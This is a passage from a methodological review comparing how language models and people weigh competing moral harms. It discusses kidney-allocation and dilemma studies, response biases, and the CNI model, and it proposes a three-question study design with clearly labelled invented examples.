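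That objection doesn't apply to their finding on indecision. When the options included flipping a coin, individual people chose the coin fairly often across all the pairs, but models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still much less often than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. A coin toss is a reasonable choice for someone who regards the two claims as equal or on a par. A model that names a patient anyway may appear to have a priority when it only leans slightly towards that patient.

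Training can change this behaviour. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each person. The best, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 77% of the forced choices, up from 58% before training and about as many as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. When a coin toss was available, the trained models chose it more often but at the wrong times, and they missed over three quarters of the cases in which a person had chosen it.

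### Dilemmas on which people disagree

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, found a similar pattern in everyday dilemmas. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, someone with two children asks whether it is all right to refuse to pay for a brother's graduate school, though they can afford it. The researchers had a model rewrite each post so that other models would be less likely to recognise it or to side with the narrator. They then asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given.

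The study compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with how often a model called it acceptable. The average gap was 25 percentage points for the best individual models and 22 for a group of models answering together. The gap was small where at least 90% of people agreed. Where people were almost evenly split, it rose to about 34 points for the GPT models, which often gave the same verdict nearly every time they were asked.

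A model could produce this pattern even if its answers always matched the majority's. If it always answers that someone was in the right, the gap is 5 points when 95% of people agree and 45 points when 55% agree. The growing gap shows that models fail to reproduce human disagreement, whereas the kidney study found that models' choices matched the minority's.

Russo and colleagues also gave models a different set of values for each answer, drawn from the reasons people had offered in similar dilemmas. This reduced the average gap from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 in the most divisive dilemmas. The models can evidently give a wider range of verdicts than they do by default.

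The dataset contains judgements about whether one person behaved acceptably, with no numerical severity ratings or choices about which harm to prevent. It is still relevant to conflicts between harms because people tend to disagree most when the considerations are closely balanced. In these cases, category weights also matter most and people are more likely to want advice.

### A bias that looks like a priority

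Models may choose differently from people because of biases in how they answer, so a researcher has to rule these out before concluding that a model has different priorities. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models had a stronger bias towards inaction than people did. Unlike people, the models also had a yes–no bias, so their advice could flip when the question was phrased the opposite way. Huang also found a strong bias towards "no" in newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

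An invented dilemma shows how these biases can look like a difference in priorities. A van is carrying the only dose of a drug to a 70-year-old. A dispatcher can redirect it to a 30-year-old who needs it just as much, and whoever doesn't get the dose will die. People and the model rate the two deaths as equally bad, and both give the younger patient a weight of 1. A bias towards inaction adds 0.2 for people and 1.5 for the model in favour of the 70-year-old. The model also has a bias of 1 towards the word "no", which people don't have.

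| Van is heading for | Question | People favour the younger patient | Model favours the younger patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The older patient | Should she redirect the van? | 69% | 18% |
| The older patient | Should she leave it on its route? | 69% | 62% |
| The younger patient | Should she redirect the van? | 77% | 97% |
| The younger patient | Should she leave it on its route? | 77% | 82% |

The weight for the younger patient is the same in every row, but a researcher who used only one row could conclude that the model puts the older patient first (from the first row) or that it favours the young even more than people do (from the third).

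Varying the default and the wording removes most of this problem, but the effects in a conjoint analysis can still mislead. With the yes–no bias left out and the results averaged over both destinations, people favour the younger patient 73% of the time and the model 65%, giving effects of 0.46 and 0.30. The model seems to give age less weight only because its bias towards inaction determines more of its choices. Comparing weights inside the logistic function avoids this error.

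These two biases can't explain why models ranked patients differently from people in the kidney experiments, because neither patient had the kidney by default and none of the questions were yes–no. The biases are a greater concern in the Moral Machine. In Takemoto's unbalanced scenarios, the option to swerve always had the same label, so a reluctance to swerve couldn't be separated from a preference for one label.

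### When the context changes

A model can reasonably change its answer when the morally relevant details of a dilemma change. Sauter and Schirmer added such details to 302 dilemmas in which an agent can break a rule, such as "do not kill", to prevent harm. In one, a criminal gang has taken hostages, and the agent can save them only by killing the gang's leader. Each dilemma had up to three variations. One stated the benefit of breaking the rule, such as preventing a greater loss of life. Another described the victims' suffering vividly, for example by mentioning terrified screams. The third replaced strangers with people close to the agent, so that the hostages became "your family".

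In the original versions, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. Nearly all of them became more willing to break it when the context changed, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that strictly followed the rules shifted about as much as the others. A shift from 20% to 30% requires an extra weight of about 0.5 in the choice formula, so a few added words can have about half the effect of the weight of 1 in the dispatcher example.

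A vivid description could make the harm seem more severe, while making the hostages family members is more likely to affect only priority. But the researchers collected no severity ratings for either version. They also didn't test whether adding morally irrelevant words would shift the answers, so part of the 5 to 15 point shift could come from changing the text at all.

People also responded to the context. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, closeness to the victims had the largest effect (12 points), followed by vivid suffering (11) and stated benefits (8). Most models, by contrast, responded most to the stated benefits. The order of the three human effects is uncertain because the survey covered only 20 dilemmas.

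How often a model agreed with people on the original dilemmas also didn't predict whether it responded to context as they did. GPT-4o mini matched people's verdict on 65% of the original dilemmas, and OpenHermes, a small open model, on 35%. But when the context stressed benefits or suffering, the changes in OpenHermes's answers followed the changes in people's more closely than GPT-4o mini's did. So a model can choose as people do between strangers but respond differently from them when one of the people at risk is a relative.

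## Study designs that can tell severity from priority

The Moral Machine and kidney studies found that models and people often choose differently, but did not measure how bad either group considered the competing harms. To establish a difference in priority, a study has to show that models and people agree on how severe a set of harms are but make different choices about which of them to prevent. The difference in choices also has to be larger than random variation and response biases could produce.

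### Why ratings or choices alone are not enough

Neither ratings nor choices alone can show a difference in priority. Two agents can give every act the same severity score and still have different category weights, while a group that prevents one kind of harm more often may do so because it judges that harm more severe. In the choice formula, higher severity and higher priority can produce the same choices, since adding γ/β to the severity of every harm of a kind and setting that kind's weight γ to zero leaves the predictions unchanged.

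A study can't tell severity from priority if it collects ratings and choices on different items. If a model matches people's ratings of published vignettes but makes different choices in trolley cases, it might also have rated the trolley cases differently than people would. Schröder and colleagues found that agreement on one set of items can disappear when a few words change, so a researcher can't assume that it carries over to another set.

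A study must also show that the severity ratings agree closely, and the absence of a significant difference is not enough to show this. With β = 2, an undetected half-point disagreement about how much worse one harm is than another would look like a category weight of 1. Before claiming a weight of that size, a researcher should show that any such disagreement is well below half a point.

### A design with three questions

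Suppose a nurse is about to slap a confused patient. In another ward, a clerk is about to move a friend ahead of another patient on a waiting list. A supervisor can reach only one of them in time. A study would need dozens of such pairs, each setting one kind of harm against another, and would ask people and models the same three questions about every pair:

1. How wrong is each act, on a scale from 0 to 4?
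2. Which act is morally worse?
3. Both acts are about to happen and you can stop only one. Which do you stop?

All three questions should describe the acts in the same words and state how many people each act affects, how likely it is to happen and whether the harm is reversible. Otherwise, respondents may fill in these details only when they have to choose, and their choice will depend on assumptions they didn't make when rating the acts. People should answer the three questions in separate sessions so that they don't just repeat their earlier answers, and models should answer each one in a fresh conversation.

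The pairs should also be new. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) had people compare answers that six models and other people gave about moral scenarios. On published scenarios, none of the models did significantly worse than people. On new scenarios that included irrelevant details, several did significantly worse than people at identifying the features that matter morally. The published scenarios may have been in the models' training data, and the moral foundations vignettes may be in the training data of any model that rates them.

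### Matching severity and varying the dose

The simplest test uses matched-severity pairs. If a respondent rates two harms as equally severe, severity can't explain a consistent preference for preventing one of them. Each group needs its own matches, because a model may give different ratings to two harms that people rate equally. The most useful pairs are those that both people and the model rate as equally severe. Researchers can analyze the other pairs with the choice formula, using each group's own ratings. Wasson and colleagues recommend checking whether models share the human severity ratings, and their transitivity tests could show whether a model can rank the vignettes by severity at all.

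In a second test, the researcher changes how much is at stake until the respondent is indifferent. In the hospital example, this could be the number of patients the clerk's friend overtakes. The table shows invented results.

| Patients the friend overtakes | People stop the slap | Model stops the slap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 94% |
| 4 | 50% | 80% |
| 16 | 20% | 50% |
| 64 | 6% | 20% |

People are indifferent between stopping the slap and stopping the queue-jumping when the queue-jumping affects four patients, and the model is indifferent at 16. Suppose both also judge the two acts equally bad at four patients. Between four and 16 patients, the model then judges the queue-jumping worse but still stops the slap, which suggests that it gives physical harm priority. A model that still stopped the slap at a million patients would either be following a strict rule or giving physical harm a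 weight too large for the study to measure.

An advantage of this test is that a number of patients means the same to everyone, whereas a point on a rating scale may not. But a larger number may affect choices more than judgements of wrongness, because stopping the clerk spares patients, while a wrongness rating is mostly about the clerk. The indifference points for "worse" and "stop" could therefore differ in people too. The model's priorities would appear to differ from people's if the gap between its two points were larger than theirs or in the other direction.

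### Order, inaction and refusals

Each prevention question needs at least four versions, two with the slap listed first and two with it listed second. In one version of each pair, the supervisor is already on her way to the nurse, so doing nothing stops the slap. In the other, she is already on her way to the clerk.

Suppose a model stops the slap in the following shares of its answers:

| | Doing nothing stops the slap | Stopping the slap takes action |
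|---|---|---|
| Slap listed first | 88% | 73% |
| Slap listed second | 50% | 27% |

Inside the logistic function, these shares correspond to totals of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their average is 0.5, which corresponds to a share of 62%, so the model slightly prefers stopping the slap. Listing the slap first adds 2 to the total compared with listing it second, and making it the default adds 1. Position therefore affects this model's answers far more than the difference between the two harms does. If a model always picks the option listed first, its answers contain no information about its priorities, even when averaged.

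Researchers should record every refusal and every failed attempt. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) reports that many apparent refusals were formatting errors, and that many models gave a valid answer to every dilemma within one or two attempts. Others needed more attempts, and small changes to the prompt could change fairly substantially how often models answered. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) counted a refusal only if the model still declined to choose after a clarification. This rule is sensible, but researchers should also keep the first response, since a model that answers only when pressed may have no firm preference.

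Studies should also let people and models say that they can't decide. A forced choice hides indifference almost completely. In Wasson's experiment, for example, Gemini sometimes gave some probability to words such as "Both" or "Neither", but never more than 0.074%. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframed alternative to each dilemma's two original options. Models agreed with people much more often when people chose one of the alternatives than when people chose an original option. A study could first let respondents decline to choose, then ask which harm they would stop if they had to choose, and analyse the two answers separately.

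### How much do people disagree?

Before comparing a model with people, a researcher needs to know how much people differ from one another. Russo and colleagues found that models differed most from people on the dilemmas that people disagreed about most, and people are likely to disagree about closely balanced harms. Researchers can estimate how much people differ by comparing two random halves of the human participants, as Dillion and colleagues did with ratings. If the model's choices differ from one half's choices by no more than the other half's do, the study has not shown that the model has a different priority.

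It also matters whether a model differs from the average person or from nearly everyone. Suppose people's category weights for physical harm are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model with a weight of 1 differs from the average person, but about 16% of people give physical harm even more weight. Estimating how much individuals vary takes many answers from each person, because a few inconsistent answers can look like an unusual set of priorities.

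The sample has to be large enough to detect the difference. Kilov and colleagues calculated in advance that 2,016 comparisons would give them an 85.6% chance of detecting a gap of 0.4 in log-odds between the best and worst of seven sources of answers. For a single type of matched pair, a study needs about 260 independent answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a weight of 0.5, which moves choices from 50% to 62%. Several answers from one person, or about one pair, are not independent, so a real study would need more answers.

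### Reading the results

The three questions together can separate several explanations that any one of them would leave open.

| Wrongness ratings | Worse-of-two judgements | Prevention choices | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and model differ | Agree | Agree | They use the rating scale differently |
| Agree | Agree | Differ | They have different priorities |
| Differ | Differ in the same direction | Differ in the same direction | They judge severity differently |
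| Agree | Differ | Differ in the same direction | The ratings miss part of the severity, or seeing both acts changes the judgement |
| Any result | Flip with the order of the options | Flip with the order of the options | Position determines the answers, which show neither severity nor priority |

When groups differ only in their ratings, their scores for harmless acts can help show whether the difference comes from how they use the scale. A group that gives higher scores even to harmless acts may be using a higher part of the scale. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, the models from xAI and Meta scored odd but harmless acts at least as high as people did, while the other models gave them an average of about 0.

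The worse-of-two question is especially important when the ratings agree and the choices differ. A respondent who picks the same act as worse and as the one to stop may consider it more severe in a way that separate ratings did not capture. If the respondent singles out an act only when asked which to stop, severity is a much less likely explanation.

### A worked example

The following data are invented. People and a model rated pairs that each contained one care violation and one fairness violation. The left column shows how much worse a group itself rated the care violation than the fairness violation. Each other cell is based on 100 answers.

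| Rating of the care violation minus rating of the fairness violation | People stop the care violation | Model stops the care violation | Model calls the care violation worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 13 | 28 | 12 |
| −0.5 | 26 | 49 | 28 |
| 0 | 51 | 74 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 87 | 74 |
| 1.0 | 88 | 96 | 87 |

Fitting the choice formula means finding the values of β and the category weight that make the observed answers most probable. For people's prevention choices, β is 1.96 and the weight for care is 0.00 (95% interval −0.21 to 0.21). For the model's prevention choices, β is 1.99 and the weight for care is 1.01 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.25). People and the model respond to severity about equally strongly, but the model chooses to stop care violations more often than their severity predicts.

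The last column rules out the possibility that the model considers care violations worse than its ratings suggest. If it did, it would also call them the worse of two violations more often than the ratings predict. Fitting the same formula to its worse-of-two answers gives β = 1.96 and a weight of 0.00, so the model gives care extra weight only when choosing which violation to prevent. Provided that people's worse-of-two answers also show no extra weight, a difference in priority should produce these results.

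The comparison was easy because β was almost the same for people and the model. A second model with β = 4 and a category weight of 2 would have twice the first model's weight, but only because it answered more decisively overall. Dividing the weight by β gives half a point of severity for both models, so they make the same trade-off. This ratio is a better measure than the weight when groups differ in how consistently they answer, although it still depends on how each group uses the severity scale. Indifference points based on numbers of victims avoid that problem.

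### How noisy ratings create false weights

The fit treats the severity ratings as exact, so random errors in them can make an agent who cares only about severity appear to have a category weight.

Suppose the true severity of physical-care violations averages 3.1 and that of loyalty violations 2.1, about the same as in the vignettes Wasson and colleagues used. A researcher finds a care violation and a loyalty violation that both scored 2.6 and treats them as a matched pair. Because 2.6 is low for a care violation and high for a loyalty violation, raters probably scored the care violation too low and the loyalty violation too high. The care violation is therefore probably the worse of the two, and an agent who stops the worse act will tend to stop it.

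The best estimate of an act's true severity lies between its score and the average for its kind:

estimated severity = *m* + λ(*s* − *m*)

Here *s* is the act's score, *m* is the average for that kind of act, and λ is the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of their variation within a kind that reflects real differences. If true severities within a kind have a standard deviation of 0.4 and individual ratings have an error of one point, the average of 30 ratings has a reliability of 0.4² / (0.4² + 1²/30) = 0.83. The estimates for the two acts are then 2.69 and 2.51. Although the two scores are identical, an agent with β = 2 and no category weights will stop the care violation about 58% of the time.

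In general, the false weight is about β(1 − λ) times the difference between the two kinds' averages. It is slightly smaller than this because uncertainty about the true severities also makes choices look less consistent. The table shows approximate results for this agent.

| Ratings per act | Reliability | Estimated β (true value 2) | False weight for care (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 1.44 |
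| 5 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.83 | 1.59 | 0.33 |
| 120 | 0.95 | 1.88 | 0.10 |

Noise can also create a false difference between people and models. If the human ratings are averages of 30 answers and the model's are as reliable as averages of 120, people will appear to give care an extra weight of 0.33 and the model only 0.10, even if both choose purely by severity.

To correct the problem, a researcher can collect two independent sets of ratings and choose the matched pairs using the first. In the example, the care violation's average rating would be 0.17 points higher in the second set, showing that the pairs are not really matched. The correlation between the two sets within each kind of act also estimates λ, so the researcher can replace the raw scores with the formula's estimates before fitting the choices.

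Repeated ratings from a model should vary the wording of the question and the direction of the scale, as Huang's 24 versions did. If a particular wording makes a model score one act too high, it may do so every time, and repeating the identical question would then give scores that agree but are inaccurate.

### Norms, consequences and inaction

When a study shows that choices differ, the difference may still have several explanations. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may follow a rule against killing, care little about the number of lives, or prefer to do nothing. Multinomial models separate these explanations by assuming that each answer results from one of several hidden processes and estimating how often each process occurs.

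The most widely used model of this kind in moral psychology is the CNI model, which Gawronski and colleagues introduced in 2017. With probability *C*, a respondent decides by the consequences. If not, she decides by the moral norm with probability *N*. If she uses neither, she does nothing with probability *I* and acts with probability 1 − *I*.

To estimate the three probabilities, researchers vary whether sacrificing someone does more good than harm, and whether acting means carrying out the sacrifice or cancelling one already planned. The table gives the probability of acting in each case for two invented respondents, a rule-follower (*C* = 0.3, *N* = 0.5, *I* = 0.6) and a passive respondent (*C* = 0.3, *N* = 0, *I* = 0.8).

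| Possible action | Probability of acting | Rule-follower | Passive respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out a sacrifice that saves five lives | *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 44% | 44% |
| Carry out a sacrifice that spares others mild discomfort | (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 14% | 14% |
| Cancel a sacrifice that would save five lives | (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 49% | 14% |
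| Cancel a sacrifice that would spare others mild discomfort | *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 79% | 44% |

An ordinary trolley problem uses only the first case, where the two respondents respond identically. When respecting the norm requires action, the rule-follower often cancels the planned sacrifice, while the passive respondent usually lets it go ahead. Subtracting the second row from the first gives *C*, which is 0.30 for both.

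Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, object that the model uses one value of *C* for all four cases, although saving five lives should influence people more than sparing them mild discomfort. The model also assumes that the norm against killing is as strong when someone has to cancel a killing as when she would have to carry one out. And it cannot represent a conflict between consequences and norms, because whenever consequences affect the answer, they determine it.

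Their alternative adds an option to skip a dilemma, which provides enough information to estimate separate values of *C* and *N* for different cases. It also allows for a respondent noticing that the norm and the consequences conflict, and then either skipping the dilemma or resolving the conflict, in which case she decides by the consequences with probability *C*/(*C* + *N*). They tested it on 787 people who judged 24 dilemmas over two sessions. A version of the CNI model with a skip option but fixed values of *C* and *N* fitted the answers badly, partly because it predicted the same rate of skipping everywhere, whereas people skipped more often when the norm and the consequences conflicted. The researchers had asked participants not to skip more than twice, so the answers probably understate how often people felt unable to decide.

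The participants also judged arguments between fictional people who disagreed about the dilemmas. From these judgements, a statistical analysis sorted 54% of participants into a group that rejected all sacrifices and 22% into a group that accepted them. Another 10% accepted a death as a side effect of saving others but not as a means, and the remaining 14% stood out for believing that people have a duty to make sacrifices for strangers. An average of these groups would describe few people, so a comparison with a language model should report which group the model resembles.

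Multinomial models do not replace severity ratings, because a high *N* shows that a norm often determines a respondent's choice, but not why. She may consider breaking the norm especially wrong, or she may give it priority for some other reason. A study could combine the methods by asking respondents how bad the killing and the lost lives are before asking them to choose.

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave dilemmas of this type to six language models, alone and in groups that discussed them. Their main analysis compares ratings in the four cases without estimating *C*, *N* and *I*. Averaged over the models, group discussion made a significant difference only where acting both respected the norm and had the better consequences. They interpret this to mean that groups are more sensitive to consequences. But a stronger norm or a weaker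 preference for inaction would also raise approval in that case, and greater sensitivity to consequences should show up mostly in the two cases where norm and consequences conflict. For example, raising the rule-follower's *C* from 0.3 to 0.5 changes her probability of acting by 16 and 14 points in those two cases, and by only 4 and 6 points in the others. Fitting the full model would have tested their interpretation directly.

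### What existing studies measure

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All except Seror's study of consistency collected verdicts on cases. Of the 69 papers, 52 (75%) compared the models' judgements with a reference, such as the opinions of crowdworkers or experts, and 28 (41%) tested whether judgements were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. Only ten (15%) assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it didn't match the reference.

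The survey counts yes/no answers, ratings and choices between options together as verdicts, so it doesn't show how many papers measured severity and priority separately. Its search ended in July 2025, and the field had been doubling in size about every 14 months. The survey also criticises almost all the studies for using scenarios in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts. The three-question design has the same limitation. It can show how a model ranks two harms that a prompt describes, but not whether the model would notice them in the middle of other work.

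A brief search of more recent papers found no study that asks people and models all three questions about the same pairs, matches severity for each group and varies the dose, though one may exist. Several studies come close to one part of this design. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, for example, 25 people and ten models used two people's past actions to judge which of them was morally better, but neither group chose which harm to prevent.

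The nearest match, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), studied responsibility for illness. It tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning. In each case, two patients needed the same kidney, and one had smoked, drunk heavily or harmed their health in another way. When asked whether this patient was responsible for the behaviour, models gave an average rating of 4.43 on a five-point scale and people gave 4.42. But 68% of people gave the kidney to the other patient, whereas most models chose at random nearly every time. Models with reasoning gave the kidney to the other patient in 9% of their answers, and models without it did so in 25%.

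The models also disagreed with people about fairness, so what looks like a difference only in priority also involves a difference in judgement. On a seven-point scale, models gave the statement that deciding by the patient's behaviour would be unfair an average of 5.6, while people gave it 3.9. The models' choices therefore followed their own view of fairness. The agreement about responsibility was also limited. When the patient could not have known about the health risks, models rated the patient as much less responsible, while people's ratings hardly changed.

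Responsibility is also different from severity. Neither the models nor the people rated how bad it would be for each patient to go without a kidney, and the human answers came from an earlier study. The researchers checked that models still preferred to choose at random when given only the allocation question and when the random option was reworded. To turn this into a test of priority, they could ask the same people and models how bad each patient's loss would be and which loss would be worse. They could then vary how many years of life each patient would gain until the respondents no longer preferred to choose at random.
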